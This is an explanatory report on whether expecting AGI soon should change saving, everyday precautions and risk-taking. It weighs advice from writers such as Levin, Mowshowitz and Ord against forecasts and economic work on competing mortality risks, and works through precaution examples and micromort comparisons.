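# Whether expecting AGI soon should change everyday behaviour and ordinary precautions

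## What do people say that expecting AGI should change?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches educated humans across nearly all cognitive tasks. Some people expect it within years, and a number of them have drawn conclusions about how much to save, which risks to take, when to have children, and whether to worry about smoking or the climate. Critics reason in the opposite direction and treat people's everyday behaviour as evidence about the belief. Much of the discussion takes place in blog posts and on forums such as LessWrong, a site about reasoning and the risks of AI, though economists and psychologists have studied several of the underlying questions.

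Some of the claims are about specific spending and saving decisions. In *Mourning a life without AI*, Nikola Jurkovic, who says he lives somewhere fairly warm, describes looking at his only pair of winter boots and thinking that he would probably never buy another, since the world as we know it would probably not last more than a decade. John-Clark Levin (2026), in *Eleven Practical Ways to Prepare for AGI*, tells people who expect AGI within a decade to take the family trip to Italy now instead of saving the money. Elon Musk has told people not to worry about saving for retirement. A sceptic may ask why people who say these things still have pensions.

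### Advice, reassurance and challenge

People make three kinds of claims about what expecting AGI soon should change. Some offer advice to live differently, such as by taking a trip, giving up a motorcycle, or copying family photographs to a drive that stays offline. Some offer reassurance that certain efforts are unnecessary, such as replacing boots or saving for retirement. Others challenge believers' sincerity, arguing that they don't really expect AGI soon because they would live differently if they did.

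People who offer advice or reassurance start from the belief that AGI is near and work out how someone who holds it should act. A reader can assess their reasoning without deciding whether the belief is true. People who make the challenge infer what someone believes from how they act, so they also need to know how the belief should affect conduct. If expecting AGI gives a woman no good reason to stop paying into her pension, her payments are no evidence about what she expects.

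A single sentence can also offer both advice and reassurance. "Take the trip" is advice, but it also implies that the money will matter less later. The reassurance is the riskier part, because someone who follows needless advice to back up files loses an afternoon, while someone who accepts a mistaken reassurance about retirement may discover at seventy that they saved too little.

Levin's post gives eleven pieces of advice, which cover money, physical risk, the timing of children, offline backups, medical prognoses, environmental habits, social media, time with elderly relatives, privacy, friendship and virtue. Levin is head of research for the futurist Ray Kurzweil, according to the Yorktown Institute's page *John-Clark Levin*. He wrote the list because when he describes superhuman AI to people, they keep asking what they should do differently in daily life. His premise is that AGI will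 probably arrive within a decade.

Several of these are good advice for most people whether or not they expect AGI, such as visiting grandparents and not driving drunk. Levin gives an AGI-specific reason for the visits: if the young may live to a healthy 200 but most people now in their eighties and nineties will die too soon to benefit, it is safer to postpone a hike in the Andes than an afternoon with a grandmother. But this only strengthens the case for something people would endorse anyway. Expecting AGI matters more where it would change someone's choice, as when Levin tells readers to spend rather than save, feel less hurry about having children, hear a doctor's "never" as "not for 5-20 years", or fret less about their carbon footprint.

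Other writers with similar expectations have produced different lists. Todd (2024), in *How can an ordinary person prepare for AGI?*, treats large savings as critical because he predicts that human wages will collapse. *How I'm preparing for AGI and ASI* (ASI is artificial superintelligence, AI well beyond human level) puts staying alive first, through exercise, a healthy diet and no alcohol or smoking, but doesn't offer its list as advice to others. The Algorithmic Bridge's *How to Draft a Low-Cost AGI-Proof Plan* calls it a terrible idea to change everything because of an uncertain prediction, and recommends a quick, inexpensive plan. *When is it worth personally preparing for AI disasters* suggests spending perhaps a week and a few hundred pounds on preparation. It agrees with Levin about the trip and the motorcycle, and disagrees with him most about children.

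Levin and Todd both take AGI seriously but give nearly opposite advice about money. They disagree about what AGI would do to wages, prices and the value of savings, so knowing when it will arrive would not settle their dispute.

### AGI, transformative AI and timelines

The definition of AGI at the head of this section is close to the one Levin gives in the comments under his post: AI that performs at least as well as educated humans on all measurable cognitive tasks. This definition implies nothing about consciousness. Other people define AGI by exam results or by the ability to do every economically valuable task, so a forecast means little unless one knows which definition the forecaster used.

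Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy and society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. It is defined by its effects, whereas AGI is defined by its abilities, and the two could arrive years apart. A laboratory could build AGI while wages, hospitals and pensions carry on as before. Less general systems, if widely used, could also transform an economy before AGI exists. Most forecasts are about AI's abilities, even though most personal decisions depend on its effects.

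In this literature, a timeline is a probability distribution over the date AGI arrives, and it is short if much of the probability lies within about ten years. Levin puts the chance of AGI at more than 50% before 2030 and more than 80% before 2037. If we take the minimum of each estimate, 30% remains for 2030 to 2036 and 20% for 2037 or later, including never. So a thirty-year-old who accepts this timeline, one of the shorter ones, still has up to a one in five chance of passing forty in a world without AGI.

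A single date leaves out that information. Two people might both name 2032 as their median, the year by which they think AGI is as likely as not to have arrived. One is nearly certain that it will come between 2030 and 2034, while the other gives a 25% chance that it will not have come by 2060. They might make the same decision about a three-year course of study, but they should decide differently about a pension.

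Readers and journalists easily overlook that a forecast spreads probability over many years. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published a scenario called *AI 2027* in April 2025, and many people took the year in the title for a prediction. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) replied in *Clarifying How Our AI Timelines Forecasts Have Changed Since AI 2027* that they had never been confident that AGI would arrive in 2027.

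Timelines also change with new evidence. The discussion under the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* lists several findings that would shift the group's estimates. One is a clear acceleration in the length of tasks AI systems can complete, as charted by the research organisation METR. Another is a solid trend in "uplift", which is how much AI speeds up people who write code with it.

### How far forecasts diverge

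The group took up the second idea in August 2026. Its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, also by Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, uses uplift and AI companies' revenue to estimate how much computing power, adjusted for better algorithms, it would take to automate coding fully. This milestone, an automated coder, is narrower than AGI. The group tracks it because AI that writes all the code for AI research could speed up everything after it. A date for the automated coder is therefore not a date for AGI or for the end of ordinary jobs.

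Predictions of when AGI will arrive vary widely. Levin thinks it will more likely than not come before 2030. Jurkovic expects it within the next decade, but he describes AI researchers as close to a consensus on a looser claim, that AI will surpass human capabilities sometime in the next few decades. A fifty-year-old could accept the looser claim and still expect to retire before it came true.

Forecasters also disagree about what current progress shows. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected high-level machine intelligence before 2030 tended to forecast faster gains on benchmarks, which are standard tests of AI ability. It adds that someone can expect rapid gains on benchmarks and still think high-level machine intelligence is far off, because they consider benchmarks a poor guide to it. It describes this as a crucial difference between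 Lifland's timeline and that of Mechanize, an AI start-up.

### Would the effects come as fast as the technology?

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will change the economy over decades, as electricity and computers did. Forecasters on Metaculus, a website that pools its users' forecasts, gave "human-machine intelligence parity" a 95% chance by 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor object that the Metaculus question tests for parity with exam questions in mathematics, physics and computer science. In their view, exam results are not enough to tell even whether AI will replace professional workers.

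Narayanan and Kapoor's main argument is that inventing AI methods, developing products and getting people to adopt them are separate processes, each with its own limits on how fast it can move. After Edison opened his first central generating station, nearly forty years passed before electricity showed up in the productivity statistics, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings and their work around production lines. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slower still where mistakes can do serious harm. They cite a tool for predicting sepsis from the health-records company Epic, which used whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics as one of its inputs. The tool looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals.

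Narayanan and Kapoor also point out that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Those figures are two years old and show little about use today. Their historical argument is stronger, and they say it holds however fast the methods improve. Its weak point is the comparison with dynamos, which could not help a factory owner redesign his factory, whereas AI at the level of educated humans could do much of the planning, programming and training that adoption requires. Such AI would have more trouble speeding up clinical trials or legislation. Narayanan and Kapoor describe their picture as the median outcome but attach no probabilities to it, so even a reader they persuade must decide how likely faster change is.

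If they are roughly right, a person could correctly expect AGI by 2030 and still be wrong to expect a different pension system or hospital in 2035.

### Four outcomes

A date of arrival therefore settles rather little. A person deciding how to live also needs some view of what the world would be like afterwards, and four outcomes cover most of what matters:

- The ordinary world. No transformative AI arrives within the period that matters for the decision. AGI may exist by then, but work, prices and medicine function much as they do now.
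- A good outcome. AI brings great material abundance and far better medicine, and the person lives to share in them.
- A catastrophe. AI kills the person along with most or all of humanity, or leaves a world so ruined that earlier preparations make no difference.
- A disruptive outcome. AI transforms the economy or society, yet money, jobs and illness still matter. Wages might collapse while rents do not, or people might live through cyberattacks, an engineered pandemic or a war.

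The probability that a decision will matter in an ordinary world, rather than one transformed by AGI, depends on when its effects arrive as well as on when AGI does. Someone deciding whether to see a dentist this month is almost certainly choosing for an ordinary world. The same person, with the same beliefs, may think an ordinary world unlikely when choosing a pension that starts to pay out in 2060.

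Much of the advice conflicts because writers concentrate on different outcomes. Levin argues for the Italian holiday because, in Levin's view, the future will probably go either very well or very badly. In a good outcome the saved money would add little to an already rich life, and in a catastrophe the saver would be dead. The argument is sound for those two cases, but it doesn't cover a traveller who reaches 2050 in an ordinary or disrupted world and needs the money. Levin does say "probably", however, and endorses an emergency fund in the comments. Todd recommends savings with the disruptive outcome in mind. *When is it worth personally preparing for AI disasters* also focuses on that outcome, arguing that preparation is useless if everyone dies and has little point if life goes on as normal, so it is worthwhile only if things go badly and one person's efforts can still help.

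*Career decisions if you take AGI seriously* leaves out extinction because it does not "change what you actually do tomorrow". That is reasonable for choosing a job next year, but less clearly so for making a sacrifice now to gain a benefit in thirty years, since a person who may not live to receive the benefit has less reason to make the sacrifice.

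## How does expecting AGI change the value of a precaution?

A precaution is something a person pays for now, in money, time or pleasure, to prevent or soften a later harm. To judge one, a person can ask how much good it would do in each of the four outcomes, weight each answer by the probability of that outcome, and add them up. The precaution is worth taking if the total exceeds the cost. Writing p for the probability of an outcome, b for the benefit in it and c for the cost now:

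net value = p(ordinary) × b(ordinary) + p(catastrophe) × b(catastrophe) + p(good) × b(good) + p(disruptive) × b(disruptive) − c

As with the dentist and the pension, the probabilities must be the ones for the date when the benefit would arrive.

Expecting AGI can lower the value of a precaution in two ways. A catastrophe may kill the person before the benefit arrives (the cut-off effect), or AI may later provide the same benefit cheaply, as when a cure for skin cancer makes years of sunscreen unnecessary (the replacement effect). Expecting AGI can also raise the value of a precaution, because a person who might live much longer or better has more to lose by dying early (the stakes effect). These three names are this report's own labels, not standard terms in economics.

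### A benefit thirty years away

Suppose a woman of thirty-five is deciding whether to do exercises that would give her sounder joints at sixty-five. All the numbers in this example are invented. She gives a 0.40 chance to an ordinary world at that date, 0.15 to a catastrophe before then and 0.45 to a good outcome. In an ordinary world she gets the whole benefit, and in a catastrophe she gets none. In a good outcome medicine has improved so much that the exercises leave her only a tenth better off than she would have been in an ordinary world. The share of the benefit she can expect to keep is:

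0.40 × 1 + 0.15 × 0 + 0.45 × 0.1 = 0.445

The exercises keep 44.5% of their benefit, so they are still worth doing if, in an ordinary world, that benefit would have been more than about 2.2 times the effort they take (1 ÷ 0.445). She should carry on if it would have been five times the effort, but stop if it would have been only one and a half times.

The exercises have lost 55.5% of their value to her, 15 points from the cut-off effect and 40.5 from the replacement effect, so her reason to exercise is weakened more by what she hopes AI will do than by what she fears. The result is fragile because it assumes that AI will fix joints in particular and that she will be able to get the treatment. If a good outcome left half the benefit instead of a tenth, the exercises would keep 62.5% of their value and would need to be worth only 1.6 times the time and effort they take.

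The example also leaves out the disruptive outcome. Suppose she moves 0.15 of the probability from the good outcome to a disruptive one, in which hospitals barely function and sound joints are worth 1.5 times as much as usual. She then keeps 0.40 + 0.30 × 0.1 + 0.15 × 1.5, or 65.5%, of the precaution's usual value. Someone who considers only abundance and extinction will miss that a precaution can be worth more in a disrupted world than in an ordinary one.

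Delay matters too. A steady 3% chance each year of leaving the ordinary world, with a quarter of the departures being catastrophes and the rest good outcomes, gives almost exactly the probabilities above after thirty years. The same assumptions give these results for other delays:

| Years until the benefit | Chance the world is still ordinary | Share of the benefit kept | Benefit needed, as a multiple of cost |
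|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 97% | 1.03 |
| 5 | 86% | 87% | 1.15 |
| 10 | 74% | 76% | 1.3 |
| 30 | 40% | 45% | 2.2 |
| 50 | 22% | 28% | 3.6 |

A steady yearly chance of AGI works much like an extra discount rate, added to any allowance a person already makes for impatience and ordinary mortality. But few forecasters think the chance is steady. For someone who expects AGI soon, the value of a precaution falls steeply as the delay before its benefit grows to ten years, and more gently after that.

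### A seatbelt

A seatbelt protects a driver from dying today, so its benefit is all the years she would otherwise lose. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that she has 45 years left in an ordinary world, 15 if there is a catastrophe and 100 in a good outcome. With the same probabilities as before, the number of years at stake is:

0.40 × 45 + 0.15 × 15 + 0.45 × 100 = 65.25

She can expect about 65 more years of life instead of 45, so the seatbelt is worth about 45% more to her. If she instead gives catastrophe a probability of 0.50 and the good outcome only 0.10, her expected remaining years fall to 35.5 (18 + 7.5 + 10), and the seatbelt is worth about a fifth less than in an ordinary world.

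Whether expecting AGI raises or lowers the value of a precaution depends on how likely a good outcome is relative to a catastrophe. Compared with the ordinary 45 years, a catastrophe takes away 30 and a good outcome adds 55. She has more to lose if 55 × p(good) is greater than 30 × p(catastrophe), so a good outcome must be more than about 0.55 times as likely as a catastrophe. The probability of an ordinary world affects the size of the change but not its direction. For someone who thinks catastrophe is twice as likely as a good outcome, expecting AGI slightly lowers the value of a seatbelt.

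This treats every year as equally valuable. If the driver doesn't much want to live past ninety and values each of the extra 55 years at a quarter of an ordinary year, she has about 47 years at stake under the first set of probabilities, hardly more than the original 45. Even under the pessimistic figure of 35.5 years, fastening the seat belt is worth the couple of seconds it takes.

The same beliefs that made the seatbelt worth more cut the value of the exercises by more than half. If AGI goes well, it would be able to repair bad joints, which would replace the exercises, but it could not help a driver who died on the road in 2026. Many precautions guard against both kinds of harm. Not smoking, for example, prevents diseases that AI might one day cure and deaths that might come before any cure.

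### Dying of something else first

Economists studied something like the cut-off effect, under the name "competing risks", long before anyone applied it to AI. A person who escapes one cause of death is still exposed to the others, so the benefit of escaping it depends on how soon the others would kill them. *Longevity Complementarities under Competing Risks* (Dow, Philipson and Sala-i-Martin, 1999) applies this idea to public health programmes such as measles vaccination and malaria prevention. Officials typically judged each programme by its effect on the disease it targeted. The paper argues that this may understate the benefit considerably, because a programme against one disease can also affect deaths from others.

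If people knew when each cause would kill them, they would gain nothing by guarding against any but the earliest. Suppose a man's heart will fail at 60 and his liver at 70. Looking after his liver gains him nothing, because he will die before it fails. If a surgeon repairs his heart so that it lasts until 80, the same care will give him extra years. An earlier working paper by Dow, Philipson and colleagues, *Health investment complementarities under competing risks*, argued that since nobody can die twice, people will not waste effort on any cause of death except the most immediate. Another version, *Disease Complementarities and the Evaluation of Public Health Interventions*, drew its evidence from the World Health Organization's vaccination programme against tetanus in newborns.

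An AI catastrophe can affect the value of a precaution in the same way as the failing heart. The more likely it is, the less a person gains by avoiding other dangers that would strike later. A treaty or technical advance that made catastrophe less likely would therefore give people more reason to guard against those dangers. The tetanus evidence concerns a familiar disease and a vaccine that works, so it is little guide to how strongly people would respond to a disputed forecast about AI.

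The strict argument fails once the length of life is uncertain, as *A Theory of Health Investment under Competing Mortality Risks* (Chang, 2002) showed. That argument treats AGI as having a date, so that if everyone will die in 2035, nothing that pays off in 2036 is worth any effort. In the paper's simplest case, each cause of death has a constant yearly rate, called a hazard, and life expectancy is 1 divided by the sum of the hazards.

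In a hypothetical example, ordinary causes of death have a combined hazard of 2% a year, so life expectancy is 50 years. Precautions that cut the hazard to 1.5% raise it to about 67 years, a gain of nearly 17. Adding a 1% yearly hazard of AI catastrophe lowers life expectancy to about 33 years without the precautions and 40 with them, so the gain is just under 7 years. The precautions lose 60% of their value but are still far from pointless, because nobody knows which danger will come first.

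Chang also showed that the link between precautions can weaken or reverse. A person who expects a shorter life can spend more of her money each year, which makes each year more enjoyable and an extra year more valuable. Money spent on staying alive also leaves less for enjoying life. In Chang's analysis, encouraging one precaution reliably encourages the others only if the precautions' combined effect on life expectancy outweighs these spending effects. A rational person therefore won't necessarily cut back on every other kind of safety as the risk of AI catastrophe rises.

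### How much is safety worth to someone who may die anyway?

Eeckhoudt and Hammitt (2001), in *Background Risks and the Value of a Statistical Life*, found that under reasonable assumptions people will pay less to reduce one risk of death if they also face others. The effect can be substantial when the other risks are large and is negligible when they are small. By this reasoning, someone deciding whether to buy a bicycle helmet can ignore a 1% chance of catastrophe, but perhaps not a 50% chance.

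There is also an argument in the other direction, which economists call the "dead-anyway" effect. The more likely people are to die, the more they will pay to lower that probability by a given amount, because money is worth less to them dead than alive. *Mortality Risk and the Value of a Statistical Life* (Breyer and Felder, 2005) traces the effect to a 1996 paper by Pratt and Zeckhauser. The two results apply to different cases. The dead-anyway effect concerns a cut of, say, one percentage point in a person's total chance of dying. With separate dangers, avoiding one helps only if the person also survives the other.

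In a second paper, Eeckhoudt and Hammitt (2001), in *Risk Aversion and the Value of Mortality Risk*, set out the standard model behind both results. A person with wealth w dies during some period with probability p, and the model gives:

expected utility = (1 − p) × (value of w if alive) + p × (value of w if dead)

People place some value on the wealth they would have at death because they can leave it to others. The amount a person will pay for safety equals the difference between the value of living and the value of dying, divided by the average usefulness of an extra pound across the two cases.

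An AI catastrophe, unusually, would kill the person's heirs too. If it has probability q, money and safety both matter only with probability 1 − q. That factor multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction and cancels out, so the amount the person should pay for safety stays the same. The risk of catastrophe makes the precaution less likely to do any good, but it reduces the expected value of the money by the same proportion.

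Expecting catastrophe weakens the case for a precaution more when the precaution means giving up enjoyment today than when it means spending money saved for the distant future. Spending the money is a smaller sacrifice only if the person would otherwise have kept it until after the danger had passed. For example, a cyclist who buys a helmet with money that would have stayed in an account until 2050 gives up something a catastrophe might have destroyed anyway. But if the cyclist stops riding because of the traffic, this summer's rides are lost whether or not a catastrophe comes.

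People can also value each remaining year more when they have fewer left. In *Health Risk and the Value of Life*, Lakdawalla and Reif (2023) applied a model of lifetime spending and health to data on American adults with different illnesses. They found that sick adults are willing to pay more than twice as much per quality-adjusted year of life as healthy adults to reduce their risk of death. This is evidence against assuming that people who expect less time must care less about keeping it. But being ill differs from expecting AGI in many ways, and people who would pay more per year would not necessarily pay more for a whole precaution when they have fewer years left.

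### The case for hedging

All these calculations depend on probabilities that nobody knows well. One response is to hedge, which means making a small sacrifice that will be wasted if the main expectation is right but will offer protection if it is wrong. Someone who expects transformative AI can hedge by keeping up ordinary precautions in case it does not arrive.

Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, argues for "broad timelines". He thinks people should take a wide range of dates seriously because experts disagree so much and each expert's own forecast is so spread out. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin, 2026), an interview summary for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, gives his median date for transformative AI as 2038. He defines this as AI that could take over the world and that at least doubles the pace of science and technology. His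 80% interval runs from about three years to more than a hundred. If a thirty-year-old agrees with him, she has an even chance of turning forty-two before such AI arrives, and about a one in ten chance of never seeing it even if she lives to 130.

Ord does not think uncertainty lets people choose whichever date suits them. He compares it to living in a town near a volcano, where some experts expect an eruption within a year and others in ten years or more. The town needs an evacuation plan in case the eruption comes soon, and it should start on earthworks to divert the lava in case there is time to finish them. A household can similarly keep some money within reach and some in a pension.

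Jeff Kaufman gives another reason for hedging in *Personal AI Planning*. He says he is raising his children for "the world of the recent past", even though he expects something different. If AI becomes extremely capable, he thinks everyone will probably end up either rich or dead, and his own choices about saving and parenting will make little difference. In his view, those choices matter most if AI turns out no more transformative than the internet.

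Kaufman is right that a person should focus mostly on the outcomes her choices can affect. But he considers mainly the benefits of a precaution, and people give up time or enjoyment for it in every outcome. The woman doing joint exercises spends the hours whether or not an ordinary world follows. That hardly matters if the exercises take ten minutes a week. If she gives up a decade of things she enjoys, however, her choice also matters a great deal in a catastrophe, because that decade may have been most of the life she had left.

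### Mowshowitz's advice to live normally

In *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2023) makes a fuller case for hedging, even though he thinks AGI built reasonably soon would very likely end in disaster. His central claim is "Normal Life is Worth Living". He argues that an ordinary future could still happen, and that someone unprepared for it will worry as it approaches. Her family will worry too, employers and colleagues may trust her less, and she may find it hard to admit she was wrong when so much depends on having been right.

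Mowshowitz mainly argues that, because of diminishing returns, a person cannot easily trade a large loss in the ordinary world for an equally large gain in the years before a catastrophe. One long-postponed trip may be wonderful, but the tenth in a row adds much less, and the money runs out. He thinks living as if there were no tomorrow can be fun for a day, a week or perhaps a month but soon feels empty. Even the shortest timelines he had seen were long enough for the bills to come due.

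Suppose someone who expects AGI soon borrows money that she must repay in 2033. If she plans to repay it, she has to start saving before then, so the loan gives her little extra to spend. Otherwise, she will be in serious trouble if 2033 turns out to be an ordinary year. Mowshowitz makes an exception for mortgages.

He also repeats a well-known story that RAND Corporation employees who planned for nuclear war did not pay into their retirement accounts because they didn't expect to live long enough to need the money. He thinks their fear may have been reasonable, given how close the Cold War came to disaster. If the story is true, their wrong prediction left them with less money than they needed in old age, but that doesn't show that their decision was wrong when they made it.

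Some of Mowshowitz's advice is weaker than the rest. His claim that living for the moment soon feels empty rests on his own judgement, and he concedes that people differ. His picture of an ordinary future is also partly out of date. In 2023 he thought AI might stall not far beyond the systems of the time, but it has since gone well past them. For example, an AI system has disproved a famous conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős, a result Ord considers impressive. Regulation and other barriers could still keep AI from changing much of the economy, which was Mowshowitz's other route to an ordinary future.

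### Hedges that are easy to undo

A person can sometimes abandon a precaution and recover most of what it cost. Mowshowitz points out that an American who empties a retirement account early pays a 10% penalty plus the tax due, and waits about a week. A commenter under *How have shorter AI timelines been affecting you* argues that a Roth account, a retirement account for money that has already been taxed, beats an ordinary taxable savings account even for someone certain the world will end by 2030. The saver pays the same tax at the start and can withdraw her contributions at any time. A commenter under *No one in my org puts money in their pension* agrees that such money is easier to withdraw than it sounds. These are American rules, and a saver who can't access her pension until she is nearly sixty has less flexibility.

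Stopping a precaution can be harder to reverse than continuing it. Someone who keeps exercising can still stop in 2030 if the evidence for a coming transformation is much stronger by then, but someone who stops now and changes her mind in 2030 cannot get the missed years back and may struggle to start again.

The difficulty of restarting a habit belongs in the calculation. Suppose a habit takes ten hours a year, so dropping it for five years saves fifty hours. If there is a 70% chance that the person will want the habit back, and restarting would take effort equivalent to a hundred hours, the expected effort of restarting is seventy hours, which is more than the time saved. These numbers are invented too, but a habit that takes little time can be worth keeping for this reason even before counting any effect on health. This reasoning does not apply to precautions that are easy to resume, such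 as buying travel insurance.

### When does a hedge cost too much?

People often defend hedging by comparing regrets. Someone who saved for a retirement that never came would regret some missed holidays, whereas someone who reached an ordinary old age without savings would regret it every day. This comparison is useful for reminding people how much they could lose, but misleading if they then ignore how likely each regret is.

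Suppose a hedge costs 40 and is worth 100 in an ordinary world and nothing otherwise. Someone who skips it ends up 60 worse off if the world is ordinary, while someone who buys it wastes 40 if it isn't. A person who only wants to minimize her worst possible regret will therefore buy it, however unlikely an ordinary world is. But if that probability is just 5%, the expected benefit is 5, and the hedge costs eight times as much as it is worth. It is worth buying only if the probability of an ordinary world is above 40%, the cost divided by the benefit.

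Ord includes this among the common mistakes in thinking about timelines. People avoid long projects because they imagine how foolish they would feel if AI made years of work obsolete. In his view, feeling like a "chump" does not show that a decision was wrong given what one knew. The risk of being overtaken by AI might cut a five-year project's expected value by a fifth or even half, but the project could still be the best choice if it would otherwise do ten times as much good as the alternative. The same reasoning applies to personal precautions. The person who did joint exercises that turned out to be unnecessary and the person who skipped them but turned out to need them may both have chosen well given what they knew.

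Ord also thinks that people working on AI's risks need not each hedge against every timeline. One researcher can prepare for AI arriving next year while another builds an institution that will matter in 2040, and both contribute to the shared effort. Private precautions are harder to divide among people. If a man spends his savings because he expects AGI by 2030, he can't use a stranger's pension to pay his rent in 2060. Couples and families can share some of the risk, but people usually have to prepare for more possibilities in their private lives than in their work.

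An hour of exercise a week, a reserve of food, an extra insurance policy and a course in a second trade might each seem a small precaution, but together they could take up most of someone's spare time and money. A person who can't fit them all in should start with those that offer the most expected benefit for the time and money they require, and drop any that barely made sense before she thought about AI. Her beliefs about AGI will mostly affect her decisions about such borderline precautions.

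Mowshowitz himself recommends some adjustments: saving most, though not all, of what one would save in a normal world, doing the most important things on one's wish list early, and giving somewhat more weight to fun. He would reconsider his advice against debt for someone who was highly confident that AI would bring enormous change very soon and had a good way to use the money now, but he did not think such confidence was justified in 2023. For someone who does have it, spending the next five years on a hedge is a much greater sacrifice than spending an afternoon on one, because those five years may be the only ones she is fairly sure of having.

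## Should someone who expects AGI take fewer risks with their life?

Many people who expect AGI soon conclude from the stakes effect that they should be more cautious. They reason that if AI may cure ageing within a few decades, they should stay off motorcycles and look after their hearts until it does. Others might instead decide to enjoy themselves while they can.

*Fantastic Voyage: Live Long Enough to Live Forever* (2004), by the futurist Ray Kurzweil and the doctor Terry Grossman, describes three "bridges" to living forever. On the first, people use existing medicine, diet and supplements to slow their ageing. That keeps them alive until biotechnology can stop disease and reverse ageing, which in turn keeps them alive until tiny machines can rebuild the body. Kurzweil, then 56, told the American Foundation for the Blind that taking care of oneself was no longer "just a matter of adding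 a few years".

Kurzweil and Grossman predicted that within a decade medicine would be adding more than a year to life expectancy every year. American life expectancy was 77.5 years in 2003 and 78.4 in 2023, according to Campbell's *CDC Reports on 2023 U.S. Mortality Released*, a gain of 0.9 years over two decades. Covid and drug overdoses held the figure down, but not by enough to hide progress on the scale Kurzweil and Grossman predicted. Kurzweil is now 78, and the biotechnology advances he called the second bridge have not yet arrived.

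Bryan Johnson, a technology entrepreneur, has taken the idea furthest in his own life. Thompson Payton (2023), in *Bryan Johnson, the tech CEO spending millions to be 18 again*, reported that he was spending about $2 million a year to slow his ageing, on a regime that included 61 pills a day and 70 pounds of vegetables a month. The first of his four rules for life is "Don't die", which he explained by saying that humanity is only steps away from superintelligence.

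A guide published online in 2025 advises readers on how to survive until the singularity, the point at which AI transforms life beyond recognition. It covers road accidents, drug overdoses, suicide and violence before infections and heart disease. That order suits younger readers, because accidents, suicide and homicide account for about 58% of deaths among Americans aged 15 to 44.

### What are the chances of living to see ageing cured?

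In 2023 a pseudonymous forum writer, born in 2001 and living in the United States, built a simple model to answer this question. In each simulated year, the person's chance of dying comes from an American actuarial table for men. AGI arrives at a random date, drawn from a curve that roughly matches the forecasts on Metaculus and has a median of 2034. It may then kill everyone, with a probability that the writer chose and made lower for later arrival dates. If it doesn't, there is an 80% chance that people eventually use it to solve ageing. This takes five years on average, and people keep dying at the usual rates until then.

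The writer ran the simulation many times for someone born in 2001. In 10% of runs the person died before AGI arrived, in 35% AGI killed them, and in 43% they lived to see ageing solved. In the remaining 12% they survived AGI but died of something else, nearly always because nobody solved ageing.

These results depend heavily on the inputs. The writer also tried a version in which AGI was three times as far away, with a median of 2056, and the chance of catastrophe fell from 15% if AGI came in 2023 to 1% if it came in 2060. The chance of dying from AGI then dropped to between 1% and 4% for most birth years. The 43% relies on an 80% chance of solving ageing, which the writer chose without much thought. Halving that chance would cut the 43% to about 22%.

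One commenter called the five-year wait extremely wild. Researchers have barely managed to slow ageing even in parts of the body, and they have to wait for people to age to test a treatment. A cleverer scientist could design a better trial but would still need years to run it. This is a good objection to the five years, but it is less serious for the young, since a 25-year-old could wait thirty years for the trials to finish.

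The writer guesses that living healthily and avoiding dangerous activities would raise a young person's chance of reaching AGI by about one percentage point. In the model, someone who reaches AGI has a 48% chance of seeing ageing solved (43 ÷ 90), so these precautions add about half a percentage point to the chance of a very long life. That gain is worth having if it takes little sacrifice, but it is much smaller than the 35% chance of dying from AGI, which the precautions would not change.

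### Which sudden risks are largest?

*How to survive until AGI* assumes that AGI is less than twenty years away and ranks the dangers a person could avoid until then. It measures them in micromorts, each a one-in-a-million chance of death. Hard drugs come first. Using heroin daily carries about a 2% chance of death each year, or 20,000 micromorts. A single use of heroin carries about 30 micromorts and a single use of MDMA about 13. A typical mountaineering trip carries around 200 and an ascent of Everest tens of thousands. A paragliding launch carries 74, a parachute jump 8, a rock climb 3 and a day's skiing 0.7.

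The author copied the figures for single drug uses from a website without knowing the website's source. But they are consistent with the yearly figure, since 20,000 micromorts a year is about 55 a day, roughly the risk of two doses.

The figures for travel are easier to check. NHTSA's *Motorcycles* (2026), a fact sheet from the US road-safety agency, gives 28 motorcyclist deaths per 100 million miles that motorcycles travelled in 2024. That is a micromort every 3.6 miles, which makes motorcycles about two thirds more dangerous than the post suggests. For cars it gives 1.05 deaths per 100 million miles, or a micromort every 95 miles, but this counts everyone who dies in the car, and many cars carry more than one person, so the risk to each person is lower.

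Gigafact (2025) reports deaths per passenger-mile, which is a more useful measure for a single traveller. It gives the rates per 100,000 miles, which must be a misprint for 100 million, because otherwise a typical driver would die within about fifteen years. The table uses Gigafact's 2022 rates for everything except motorcycles.

| Way of travelling | Miles per micromort in the post | Miles per micromort in US data |
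|---|---|---|
| Motorcycle | 6 | 3.6 |
| Car | 250 | 185 |
| Train | 6,000 | 3,300 |
| Airliner | 1,000 | 100,000 |

The post is most wrong about flying. It advises people to replace long drives with a flight or, preferably, a train, but in the United States airliners are much safer than trains. A single crash can change a year's figure for airline deaths, as when 67 people died in a collision near Washington in January 2025. Small planes are more dangerous than airliners. The National Safety Council's *Airplane Crashes* counts no deaths on board major scheduled airlines in 2024, but 300 in general aviation, which includes private flying.

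These are averages, and a traveller can get her own risk below them. Of the motorcycle riders who died in 2024, 26% were over the alcohol limit. Among all riders in fatal crashes, 37% were speeding and 35% had no valid licence. A sober, licensed rider who keeps to the speed limit probably faces a lower risk than average, although NHTSA can't say how much lower without knowing how many miles such riders travel. She would have to be almost 27 times safer than the average rider to match the average for cars.

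The post assumes that a person drives 250 miles a week and that not wearing a seatbelt doubles the risk of dying. At the post's rate of one micromort per 250 miles, wearing a belt saves about 50 micromorts a year, or about 70 at one per 185 miles. By the post's guess, slightly drunk drivers run ten times the usual risk, or one micromort every 25 miles, and they also endanger other people.

The post leaves out suicide, which the 2025 guide ranks third. The guide recommends treating mental illness early, keeping up close relationships and limiting access to lethal means. For a young adult with depression, getting help may matter more than any change in how she travels.

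### Is cryonics worth 500 micromorts?

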